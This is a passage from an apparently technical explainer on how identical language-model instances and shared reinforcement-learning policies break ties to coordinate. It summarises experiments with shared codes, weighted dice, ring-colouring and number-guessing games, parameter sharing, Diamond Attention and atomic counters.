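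This threshold rule works well when each instance has its own random code, because the code then serves as a private random draw. When all four have the same code, they all calculate the same answer. The average participation rate was still close to a third, so a developer who checked only that rate would have missed the problem.

The time-stamped codes were all different, but each began with its creation time in milliseconds. For codes created in September 2026, the result is about 1/157 regardless of the remaining characters. Nearly every instance participated because this is below 1/3. Codes of this kind will keep giving results below 1/3 for almost 3,000 years.

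Without an identifier, GPT-6 Sol participated 24% of the time, and its groups were unanimous only slightly more often than if each instance had chosen independently at that rate. The shared code therefore made the results worse, because the instances calculated from it instead of relying on their varied sampling. Gemini 3.8 Flash never participated without an identifier.

When GPT-6 Sol's instances had short labels (the numbers 1 to 4), instance 3 always participated, instance 1 nearly always did, instance 2 almost never did, and instance 4 did about a third of the time. No group was unanimous, but too many instances participated, and the loss was 0.075.

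Some models depend less on the identifier. Groups of GPT-6 Luna that shared a code were unanimous 33% of the time. When Ezaki and colleagues switched off reasoning in three of the models, including GPT-6 Sol, none followed the threshold rule. They didn't test groups that mixed models, but mixing might not help, because GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice more than 90% of the time when given the same codes.

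When the prompt also told each agent to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others, groups with a shared code were still unanimous 61% of the time for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sharing a code raised the loss by 0.12 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.06 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 0.17 for both models without this instruction. With no code at all, the instruction made GPT-6 Sol do worse, and it participated only 3% of the time. Giving each instance its own code alongside the shared one helped more. The instances mostly used their own codes, and the loss stayed close to its level with private codes alone.

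Each study was run only once, with small groups and mostly one wording of the prompt, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other prompts. The researchers made most of their predictions before collecting the data, and some were wrong, including those for the labels 1 to 4.

### A die with adjustable weights

A model could also decide for itself when to randomize. Wang (2026) tested this in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, using instances that have no memory and see only their own and their neighbours' states.

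Wang first described a simple model of a magnet, in which physics determines the probability of each of two states. All four language models returned the more likely state every time, even though some had worked out the correct probability in their reasoning. One reply read, "I have no random number generator here, so I took the more likely outcome." When a tool supplied a random number, their choices matched the correct probabilities.

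In the next test, each instance takes one of three roles and has six neighbours. Each neighbour in the same role counts as one conflict, and the team's goal is to have none. Each instance can use a die, a tool that picks a role at random using weights the instance chooses. The prompt doesn't specify when to roll it, and the instance may ignore it.

An instance can get stuck in a role that conflicts with a neighbour's. Suppose an instance has role C, and three of its neighbours have role A, two have role B and one has role C. It has one conflict now, and would have two if it switched to role B or three if it switched to role A. This is a *local optimum*, meaning that no single change of role would reduce the number of conflicts, but if every instance in this position keeps its role, the conflict never goes away.

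Wang measured how often each model left this position on a weighted roll of the die. Then 81 instances of each model played together on a lattice for up to 40 rounds:

| | Left the local optimum | Conflicts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 21 of 96 queries | 0 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0 of 496 | 17 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 4 of 2,096 | 17 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 0 of 2,096 | 22 |

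Without the die, no model ever left its current role. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 gave average weights of 0.74 to staying, 0.26 to the role with one extra conflict and almost nothing to the worst role. On the lattice, it reached zero conflicts at round 22 from one starting arrangement and at round 34 from another. It never rolled when it had no conflict, so the lattice then stayed free of conflicts.

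Wang asked Claude Opus 5.5 for its reasons in a separate set of queries. All ten replies that left the local optimum gave the same reason: the neighbour in the same role faces the same situation, so if both stay, the conflict remains, and a random roll can separate them. This is the argument for randomizing in the two-bug game. But on the lattice, neighbours never moved at the same time, so two of them couldn't repeatedly make the same move together, and the die was needed only to get instances out of a local optimum.

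In Wang's traffic test, twelve instances moved simultaneously around a three-lane track, six in each direction. Each could see two cells ahead and behind, and could go straight, move ahead into a neighbouring lane or wait. If two tried to enter the same cell, neither moved. Wang ran the test on two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Each model had one run with the die and one without it from each of two starting arrangements, for a total of eight runs of 100 rounds each.

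All four runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and one run with GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the die, ended with every lane one-way. Most instances that met head-on had different surroundings, which was often enough to make them choose different moves. When an instance stayed blocked and saw the same scene again, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer about half the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty.

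The die therefore helped GPT-6.2 Astra most, reducing the average number of stuck instances per round from about three of the twelve to fewer than 1.5. For Claude Opus 5.5, the die only added noise, and the lanes settled later, in round 76 instead of 62 from one start and in round 72 instead of 49 from the other. Each condition was run only once, so these differences in timing could easily be due to chance. The counts for single instances are based on far more data.

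### Supplying the randomness

Instances need an outside source of randomness when their inputs are identical and the same prompt keeps producing the same choice. A developer can check for this by sending exactly the same prompt many times and counting how often two answers match. Any record number, code or date that real instances would share should stay the same throughout the test. If each test request had a different code, GPT-6 Sol would appear to choose independently, and the problem would show up only when real instances shared a code.

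The safest source of randomness is ordinary code that draws a separate number for each instance and each decision, then puts it in the prompt. Models are good at using such a number. In all 768 answers in the group task, three models participated exactly when their private random number was below 1/3. In an example from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a model given the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and correctly chose the fifth colour. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this well enough to pass the statistical test for a random digit.

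Letting the model write its own code to draw a number is riskier. When Gemini models did this, the environment that ran the code gave the same results every time, probably because it started from a fixed seed. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock helped, but requests made at almost the same moment could still produce certain numbers more often. This matters because identical instances often start together. If the model is asked to make up a seed, its choice of seed is biased instead.

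Two instances in the two-bug game still collide half the time even when each has a private random number. A developer who can put a different random number in each prompt can usually label the instances "instance 1" and "instance 2" instead and add a rule that divides the work. Random numbers are more useful when separate programs launch the instances and nobody can assign unique labels. They also help with retries after a collision, as long as each retry gets a new number.

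A die with adjustable weights suits choices that depend on the model's judgement. For example, if one bug matters more than the other, the model could judge by how much, set the weights to match and let the tool make the draw. But three of Wang's four models almost never used the die to leave a local optimum, so a developer should probably say in the prompt when to roll it.

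## Do instances settle into roles when they see results?

Many jobs last for several rounds. Even if an instance receives no messages, it can see its own last choice and how the last round turned out. That could be enough to make identical instances behave differently from then on. If sampling makes two instances choose differently in round 1, each could keep repeating its choice, as in Musical Chairs. A *role* here means a difference in behaviour that lasts over several rounds.

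Copies of some models do badly without a history of earlier rounds. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play each other in one-round games. A score of 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the benchmark for players who randomize independently, and −1 is the worst. In games that reward different choices, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Sinishaw and colleagues say the copies had no player number to break the tie. But indistinguishable instances can't do that much better than independent random draws, so something in the prompts, such as the layout of the payoffs, probably distinguished them.

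### Two colours on an odd ring

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) gave instances a history to learn from. It arranged 3, 5 or 11 instances in a ring. In every round, each instance chose one of two colours at the same time as the others, and each pair of neighbours with the same colour counted as a conflict. Two colours can't alternate all the way round an odd-numbered ring, so the best possible result is one conflict.

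The obvious rule is to switch to the colour that your neighbours aren't using. If all the instances start with the same colour and follow this rule, they switch together forever. On a ring of three, the loop ends if one instance stays put while the others switch:

| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | red | red | red | 3 |
| **All switch** | blue | blue | blue | 3 |
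| **All switch** | red | red | red | 3 |
| **Instance 1 waits** | red | blue | blue | 1 |

Parsaee and colleagues used two scores. If *c*ₜ is the number of conflicts in round *t* of *T*, proximity to the optimum is

$$100\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_t-c_{\text{best}}}{c_{\text{start}}-c_{\text{best}}}\right)$$

Stability is the percentage of rounds in which the number of conflicts didn't rise. The scores were:

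| | o3 | GPT-4.1 Nano | Update with probability 0.3 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proximity, ring of 3** | 72.5 | 1.2 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| **Proximity, ring of 5** | 57.5 | 4.4 | 80.0 | 54.4 |
| **Proximity, ring of 11** | 69.9 | 2.5 | 83.2 | 50.0 |
| **Stability, ring of 3** | 98.7 | 98.7 | 89.3 | 86.7 |
| **Stability, ring of 5** | 100.0 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 85.3 |
| **Stability, ring of 11** | 99.0 | 89.0 | 93.0 | 66.7 |

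The third column gives scores for a simple program in which each place updates its colour with probability 0.3 in each round. If all three places on a ring start with the same colour, the tie breaks when one or two of them switch. The chance of this in the first round is 1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³, or 63%.

This program came closer to the optimum than o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on every ring. But o3 was more stable. On the ring of three, o3 increased the number of conflicts in one round out of 75, compared with eight rounds for the program. GPT-4.1 Nano was just as stable there, but only because its instances were stuck in a loop, all switching together. Every link was already in conflict, so the result couldn't get worse. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini also failed to escape this loop.

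Each instance could write itself a private note, which reappeared in its next prompt. On the ring of 11, o3's notes often began with the obvious rule. After some oscillation, one note changed to "If in conflict, wait one turn before switching to see if neighbors resolve it." In a run on the ring of five, instances 1, 2 and 5 held their colours in the third round while the other two kept switching, and the ring was down to one conflict in the next round.

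If all five instances had adopted this waiting rule in the same round, they would all have waited and then all switched, and the tie would have remained. The rule worked because some instances waited while others didn't. Sampling at temperature 1 may have caused that difference, but each prompt also contained the instance's own node number and its neighbours' numbers, so the instances were always distinguishable.

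One GPT-5.1 instance used these numbers explicitly. It saw from the history of repeated conflicts, in which all the colours matched, that the instances were stuck, and it used the identifiers to decide which of them should move. Its rule was "smallest id switches, larger ids stay". On a ring of three, this immediately leaves only one conflict.

Parsaee and colleagues also copied o3's final notes into o3-mini's prompts. Without the notes, o3-mini had consistently failed to escape the loop on the ring of three, but with them it escaped in two of three attempts. As in Yuan and colleagues' tests, a weaker model could follow a rule it hadn't found for itself. The samples were small, though, with five runs of 15 rounds for each setting in the main experiments and only a limited trial of GPT-5.1 on the smallest ring.

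### Guesses that must add up

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of ten instances, some of them without labels. Each instance guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every instance learns only whether the total was too high or too low. It sees its own past guesses but not the others' guesses or the size of the group.

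Suppose the target is 73. If all ten instances guess 7, the total is 70, and if all ten guess 8, it is 80. Instances that always make the same guess will swing between these totals. They could reach 73 if seven guessed 7 and three guessed 8.

A group that solves the game may have been lucky with its random draws, since solving it doesn't require lasting roles. If each instance chooses 8 with probability 0.3 and 7 otherwise, choosing again each round, exactly three choose 8 in 27% of rounds. If each chooses 7 or 8 with equal probability, this happens in 12% of rounds, so the group would need eight or nine rounds on average.

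Riedl tested for roles separately. The first step is to subtract an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 73, the share is 7.3, so a guess of 8 becomes 0.7. If *y*ᵢₜ is the result for instance *i* in round *t*, the full statistical model is

$$y_{it} = \beta_0 + u_t + a_i + b_i t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here β₀ is the overall average and *u*ₜ captures swings shared by the whole group. The term *a*ᵢ measures whether an instance tends to guess higher or lower than the others, *b*ᵢ measures whether its guesses drift differently over time, and εᵢₜ is noise. Riedl fitted the model without *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, then added *a*ᵢ, then *b*ᵢ. A group counts as differentiated if either addition improves the fit significantly at the 5% level. With two tests, up to about one group in ten could pass by chance.

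The prompt had three versions. The plain version explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona version also gave each instance a different character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third version added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

With GPT-4.1, Riedl ran 200 groups for each version. Differentiation was more common with personas and most common with the added instruction, but success rates didn't differ significantly. Four other models played in 100 groups per version:

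| | Solved, plain | Solved, persona | Solved, think about others | Differentiated, plain | Differentiated, persona | Differentiated, think about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

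Differences between instances aren't enough for a group to hit its target. With the smallest model, most groups were differentiated, yet most kept overshooting the target in both directions. Failed groups also play more rounds, so the test has more data and can detect smaller differences.

The plain version is the best test of whether history can make instances behave differently, because their prompts start out identical. Most of its groups still became differentiated. Binary search could make a chance early difference last, because if one instance guesses 12 in the second round and another guesses 13, they have different ranges to halve from then on. Riedl attributes the differences in this version to random noise and temporary drift, and finds more stable identities when the instances have personas.

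However, personas are labels that the instances have before the first round. Riedl found no sign that it mattered which personas a group had, as we would expect if personas mainly serve to tell the instances apart. No version asked instances to think about one another without also giving them personas, so the experiment can't show whether that instruction would have the same effect without them.

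Qwen3 had trouble with the game itself. An instance might find that 8 was too low and 9 too high, then keep rereading the instructions because no whole number lies between them, overlooking that the others might have changed their guesses. Riedl added a line telling Qwen3 to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. That line may have helped the groups by making some instances repeat their guesses, so Qwen3's results aren't directly comparable with other models'.

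Several checks suggest that the differences weren't only a matter of some instances adjusting faster than others. About a third of the groups had significantly different rates of drift, but instances also differed in their average level when the model left drift out. Riedl's broader claim, that some groups are more than collections of individuals, is less secure. One test asks whether the group's total error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do:

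$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

*V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is instance *k*'s guess relative to its equal share, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. Riedl compared *S* with its value on shuffled data. Only 3.5% of GPT-4.1 groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance would normally produce, but a test combining all the groups was highly significant.

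The results of a related test depended on the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and compared the groups with simulated players who all used binary search, only the think-about-others groups passed. With a simpler correction for trends over time, those groups were the only ones that failed.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. The agents saw past attendance and exchanged no messages. They fell into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types, but many had been given personalities in advance, such as being cautious and preferring to stay at home, so the types may not have come only from seeing results. The types also didn't prevent overloads. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller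 ones in 53.8%. If each agent had requested a unit at random with probability equal to capacity divided by group size, overloads would have occurred in 26% of rounds for three agents sharing one unit and 31% for four sharing two.

### People who hold still

Riedl's game comes from an experiment with people. In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) had 106 students play it without talking, in 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. In half the games, the feedback also included the size of the error.

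Roberts and Goldstone measured how strongly each person reacted to feedback. If *G*ᵣ is a person's guess in round *r*, their *reactivity* is *G*ᵣ − *G*ᵣ₋₁ after "too low" and *G*ᵣ₋₁ − *G*ᵣ after "too high". It is positive if they raise their guess after "too low" or lower it after "too high", and zero if they repeat their guess.

In groups of ten or more, some people kept adjusting while others reacted little or not at all. Individuals became more consistent over the rounds, and groups whose members differed more in their reactivity finished faster. In interviews, many members of large groups said they stopped reacting near the target because they assumed someone else would make the last correction. Stopping early can fail if everyone does it. At least one person in each large group tried to offset an expected overreaction by moving the opposite way, which slowed the group down.

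Only four groups were this large, and Roberts and Goldstone call the findings preliminary. The students also differed from the start and could see how many others were in the room. Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2023) later suggested in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* that roles emerge when people complement what they expect others to do. Two instances with identical histories would form the same expectation, so they need to differ in some other way for this to work.

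A simulation by Roberts and Goldstone suggests that the players needn't be different kinds of people. Its agents all ran the same program. Each drew a reaction size at random, kept it until the feedback changed direction, and then might reduce it. In games where the feedback didn't include the size of the error, these agents took 10.3 rounds on average, almost the same as the students' 10.5. Agents that drew a new reaction size every round took 13.6.

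Language models rarely settle on one guess in this way. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) had four models play with the same group sizes and targets as the students. In games where players saw the size of the error, 4% of people in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large groups kept one guess for a whole game, but no language-model player did. The models also overcorrected. When the total was 10 too high, groups of people lowered it by roughly 8, while model groups lowered it by roughly 14. Most models, unlike people, didn't get faster with practice.

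Groups can also win without lasting roles. In groups of four to seven, DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning needed an average of 8.1 rounds when it saw the size of the error and 7.6 when it didn't, while people needed 8.7 and 10.8.

Asking for roles directly didn't reliably help. Maini and colleagues told instances in small groups to develop a consistent, unique role, and also showed them the group's total. Three models each played with both kinds of feedback, and they took longer with these prompts in five of the six cases. The prompts named the players by letter but didn't specify which player should react more. Mixing models in one group made their behaviour more varied without improving the results.

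Maini and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to repeat its previous guess more often. During training, the chance that it did so rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. Groups using a version from partway through training often solved the most games. Like the program that updated its colour with probability 0.3, these instances could do well by each repeating its guess some of the time, without any permanent roles.

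It is unclear how much lasting roles helped the language models that succeeded. Riedl's plain groups developed differences without labels, but Riedl compared them with simulated players who all used the same deterministic search. Comparing them instead with players who made a fresh random choice between neighbouring numbers each round would show whether the instances gained anything by staying different from one round to the next.

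## Can one trained policy give its copies different roles?

Maini and colleagues changed how whole groups behaved by training one model and running copies of it. Researchers often train teams of robots or game characters in the same way. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, agents receive a reward for how well their team did, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. With *parameter sharing*, a single neural network controls every agent. This method is popular because the network learns from all the agents' experience. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces it to work by Tan in 1993.

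Developers can also train language models this way. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training groups of language-model agents, has a setting in which all the agents share one model and differ only in their role prompts, inputs, outputs and places in the workflow. If those are also the same, nothing distinguishes the agents, so training can't give them different roles.

### What a shared policy can learn

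In the two-bug game, a deterministic shared policy scores 0. A shared policy that takes A with probability α scores 2α(1 − α) on average, because the copies choose independently. The slope of this score is 2(1 − 2α), which is positive below 1/2 and negative above it, so training pushes α towards 1/2 and stops at a score of 0.5. Fu and colleagues used this argument in 2022 to prove that a shared policy can't learn the game, however long it trains.

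Patil and colleagues later ran six standard training methods on the game. All six scored 0.5 when the agents sampled their actions and 0 when they took the most probable action. Researchers often turn off sampling when they evaluate a finished policy, but in this game sampling is the only thing that lets the agents act differently from each other.

The loss can be much larger in bigger teams, as Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown. Their game has an even number of agents, *n*, and two actions, 0 and 1. The team scores 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. Any other combination scores 0. If every agent chooses 0 with probability θ, the expected score is

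$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2} = 2\,[\theta(1-\theta)]^{n/2}$$

The product θ(1 − θ) is at most 1/4, which it reaches at θ = 1/2. Agents with their own policies can always score 1, so the ratio of the best shared score to the best possible score is

$$\frac{J^*_{\text{share}}}{J^*} = 2\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

This is 1/2 for two agents, as in the two-bug game. It is 2/16, or 1/8, for four agents and 1/512 for ten.

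The choice of reward makes this bound especially low. Four agents can split evenly in six ways, but the game rewards only the two in which agents 1 and 2 match. If every even split counted, the best shared policy would succeed 3/8 of the time.

Agents with separate networks can learn the two-bug game. If they take A with probabilities *p* and *q*, they succeed with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and the slope in *p* is 1 − 2*q*. Once one agent favours A, training therefore moves the other towards B, which moves the first further towards A. Two networks that started exactly equal and received exact updates would stay equal and end up each choosing A half the time, but random starting weights or noise in the training games normally prevent this. Those random differences determine which agent ends up with A, so agents from different training runs may choose the same bug when paired.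 Other-play was meant to address this problem.

Fu and colleagues also prove that *value decomposition*, another common training method, can't represent the game even with separate networks. Each agent scores its own actions, and the best team action must combine each agent's top-scoring action. If agent 1 scores A above B, then B–A can't count as a best team action, even though it is as good as A–B. If both agents score their two actions equally, all four combinations count as best, including the collisions.

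### Adding an agent number

One policy can give each agent a different role if the network's input includes an agent number, like a label in a prompt. Fu and colleagues tested this in Bridge, where two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge and must swap places, but only one can cross at a time. The farther they are from their goals, the more points they lose. A shared policy scored −0.64 without agent numbers and −0.48 with them, which is the best possible score. Separate networks also scored −0.48.

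Numbering the agents also helped in most of ten combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft. In one where five marines fight six, the win rate was 35% for a plain shared network, 89% for a shared network with numbers and 44% for separate networks. Separate networks did worse than the numbered shared network in the larger battles, probably because there was much more to train. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend always including agent-specific information in the input.

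However, a number in the input doesn't guarantee that training will make use of it. *HyperMARL* compared the options on its divergence game (Specialisation) and convergence game (Synchronisation), over ten steps in which agents could see everyone's earlier actions. The average rewards were:

| | Divergence, separate networks | Divergence, shared | Divergence, shared with number | Convergence, separate networks | Convergence, shared | Convergence, shared with number |
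|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 agents** | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| **4 agents** | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| **8 agents** | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| **16 agents** | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In this divergence game, two agents that always collide earn 0.5, and two that flip coins average 0.75. When given numbers, the shared network earned only 0.64, less than coin flips would, even though its input contained everything it needed for a perfect score. The numbers also made convergence less reliable.

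*HyperMARL* attributes the failure to conflicting updates. Suppose agents 1 and 2 observe the same thing, but 1 should take A and 2 should take B. Most of their input is identical, so the updates from their experience push the same weights in opposite directions. When the input was only the agent's number, without observations, the conflict almost disappeared and the divergence score rose. Most tasks need observations, though, so *HyperMARL* gives the number to a second network that generates the weights of each agent's policy. The policy takes only the observation as input. In a simulated task where four agents needed different behaviours, this method matched separate networks.

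Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that numbering the agents affected their coordination even when they were all heading for the same goal on a grid. Numbered agents coordinated reliably on small, uncrowded grids, but unnumbered agents did not do so at any grid size or density.

Similar interference can occur when language models are trained in several roles. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as a searcher and a generator, using either one small set of added weights for both roles or a separate set for each. Shared weights performed slightly better early in training, but separate weights then did better, and the gap kept growing.

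Sharing a policy isn't always the main cause of such delays. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in a voting workflow. The shared policy took 281 steps to reach 90% of a reference gain, but only 136 when the researchers weighted each role's responses by their typical length. Separate policies took 109 steps on a similar measure. Much of the delay therefore came from how training divided its updates among the roles. The roles had different jobs from the start, so the results concern interference between roles, not ties between identical agents.

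### Acting in sequence

Agents can also take turns choosing, with each one seeing the choices made before its own. For two agents, the probability of a pair of actions is then

$$\pi(a_1, a_2) = \pi(a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid a_1)$$

In the two-bug game, the agent that goes first can take either bug, and the second learns to take the remaining one. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer, which generates the team's actions one at a time, as a language model generates tokens. In Patil and colleagues' tests, it solved the game perfectly with both two and three players.

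A sequential policy can also learn every solution. With four agents and four options, 24 of the 256 combinations give each agent a different option. Fu and colleagues found that separate networks always settled on just one of the 24, while a sequential policy used all of them. In Bridge, the second agent to choose waits if the first crosses and crosses if the first waits.

To take turns, however, the agents need an order and must pass on their choices. Patil and colleagues object that if identical agents can agree on who goes first, they have already broken the symmetry. Taking turns also takes one round per agent. A controlling program can easily supply the order, and Patil and colleagues don't claim that their method coordinates better than a sequential one when a sequential one is available.

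The order in which agents choose their actions can affect what they learn. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) gives an example with two agents, where the team gets 100 if both choose B and 1 if both choose A, but loses 100 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A. If agent 1 goes first and tries B before agent 2 has learned to follow with B, the loss makes agent 1 less likely to try B again, and the team can get stuck on A. Some researchers train the order along with the actions, but ten agents have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

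### Drawing a rank at random

Patil and colleagues' method, *Diamond Attention*, replaces the fixed order with random ranks. It builds on *attention*, a standard part of neural networks that combines information from several sources, giving more weight to sources that seem relevant. At each step:

1. Every agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the team.
2. The network scores how relevant each agent and each task is to the decision.
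3. Each agent masks every peer whose number is lower than its own.
4. The network turns the remaining scores into weights, and all the agents act at the same time.

If *r*ᵢ is agent *i*'s number, the mask adds −∞ to its score for every agent *k* with *r*ₖ < *r*ᵢ and leaves its other scores unchanged. The network computes weights with the same exponential formula that turns token scores into probabilities. A score of −∞ gives a weight of zero, so the agent ignores that peer completely. For three agents, the result might be:

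| | Number drawn | Peers it attends to |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0.7 | none |
| **Q** | 0.5 | P |
| **R** | 0.3 | P and Q |

All three can still see every task. They run the same network on otherwise identical inputs, but each attends to a different set of peers. In the two-bug game, the network can learn to take A when no peer is visible and B when one is.

This method uses one round of communication, so it falls outside the setting in which instances can't exchange messages. Without the broadcast, two agents that each pick one of two bugs at random collide half the time, and they can't add more bugs to make that less likely. With the broadcast, they can make matching numbers less likely by drawing from as large a range as they like. If each of *n* agents draws and shares *k* random bits, the chance that all their numbers differ is the same as when *n* instances choose evenly among 2ᵏ tasks.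 Patil and colleagues prove that this is also the best chance *n* identical agents have of choosing *n* different options after such an exchange. For two agents, it is 50% with one bit each and 99.9% with ten.

In the experiments, Diamond Attention succeeded every time in the game with two players and two options and in the game with three of each, whether or not the agents sampled their actions. Patil and colleagues also tested one version without the mask and another that replaced it with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network without ranking the agents. In the two-player game, both versions scored 0.5 with sampling and 0 without it, the same as an ordinary shared policy.

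The method failed in this game when a player was added. After training with two players and three options, it scored 0 with three players, while random choices would have scored 0.22. In the two-player game, no agent sees more than one peer, so the network probably never learned what an agent that sees two should do. Training on five players and five options also failed. Random choices succeed only 3.8% of the time in that game, so the agents rarely receive a reward to learn from. A short program that sorts the numbers and assigns the first option to the highest, the second to the next highest, and so on would work for any number of players.

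Diamond Attention generalized better in tasks with richer feedback. Patil and colleagues trained it on teams of four and ran it on teams of two to eight without retraining. In one task the agents spread out to cover landmarks, and in another they collected food that kept reappearing. Diamond Attention beat two other methods that accept different team sizes. In the food task, it did about as well without the mask, because the agents were in different places, so their observations already set them apart.

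The mask mattered more when Patil and colleagues trained a policy on one StarCraft-style battle and tested it on a larger one:

| | Battle used in training | Larger battle |
|---|---|---|
| **With the mask** | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| **Without the mask** | 100% | 0% |
| **With dropout instead** | 100% | 0% |

Unstructured noise therefore didn't provide what the ranking did. The mask did reduce the win rate in the original battle, but Patil and colleagues suggest that the masked model was learning a more general solution.

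Because the agents draw new numbers at every step, their ranks keep changing. That suits tasks involving landmarks or food, where agents can adjust as they move. For a task like fixing a bug, drawing once and keeping the rank until the work is done would make more sense. The broadcast also has to reach every agent, because agents that miss a number could work out conflicting ranks.

### Switching between plans together

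A single public draw reaches every agent too, but it doesn't give them different ranks. It can help agents that already have different roles change plans together. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that learn from records of past behaviour. Suppose the first agent takes A and the second takes B in half the records, and they swap in the other half. If each agent independently learns to copy its own part, each takes A half the time, so they collide half the time.

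The solution by Lee and colleagues is a random signal, *h*, that both agents see:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ***h* = 0** | A | B |
| ***h* = 1** | B | A |

If *h* is a fair coin, the pair follows each plan half the time and never collides. In general, the team's policy is a mixture of joint plans:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_h \rho(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i, h)$$

Here ρ(*h*) is the probability of the signal, and *o*ᵢ is what agent *i* observes. Given the signal, the agents act independently. Choosing among *K* plans takes log₂ *K* bits, rounded up, so five bits are enough for the 24 ways to give four agents different options. The agents don't have to send messages while they work, because each can compute the same signal from a common seed.

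The subscript on πᵢ shows that this construction presupposes labels. Lee and colleagues give each agent its own set of weights, and in the table above, agent 1 and agent 2 respond to the same signal in opposite ways. Suppose instead that both agents have the same policy and observation, and take A with probability α*ₕ* when the signal is *h*. Their chance of success is then

$$\sum_h \rho(h)\,2\alpha_h(1-\alpha_h) \le \frac{1}{2}$$

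This is no better than flipping separate coins without a signal, because the signal identifies the team's plan but not each agent's part in it.

If the agents have labels, they can get a perfect score without a signal. The signal is useful when the team needs to vary its plan, for example to share out an unpleasant job, to be unpredictable to an opponent or to reproduce all the behaviour in its records.

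Zhao, Gao and Li use a different kind of shared signal to avoid choosing an order. A central controller computes a "consensus" vector from all the observations. This vector is a list of numbers that represents the team's strategy. The agents then act at the same time, each using the vector and a summary of its own observation. The design did well on benchmarks including StarCraft, football and simulated robots. But two agents with the same observation also have the same summary, so they have the same probability of taking each action. In the two-bug game, they would still succeed at most half the time.

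## How can a shared lock or file settle conflicts?

A shared object can break the tie between identical instances by changing what they read. The simplest one is a counter that starts at 0 and that every instance can reach through a tool. Each instance performs one operation on it, which returns the current value and adds one:

$$t \leftarrow c, \qquad c \leftarrow c + 1$$

Here *c* is the counter and *t* is the number the instance receives, its ticket. This operation, called *fetch-and-add*, is *atomic*, which means that the computer finishes one request before it starts the next. In the two-bug game, one instance receives 0 and the other receives 1. If the prompt says that 0 takes A and 1 takes B, they fix both bugs every time, even at temperature 0. With a longer list, the instances can use their tickets as labels for the remainder rule.

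The two instances may write the same text until they request a ticket. Their order of arrival then distinguishes them, because the request that arrives first, even by a microsecond, gets the lower number. A ticket of 7 also shows that seven requests came before it, so the counter, which someone has to set up, is an indirect channel between the instances.

### Why reading and writing are not enough

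Suppose the counter is an ordinary file, and each instance reads the number in it and then writes back a number one higher. The steps can interleave like this:

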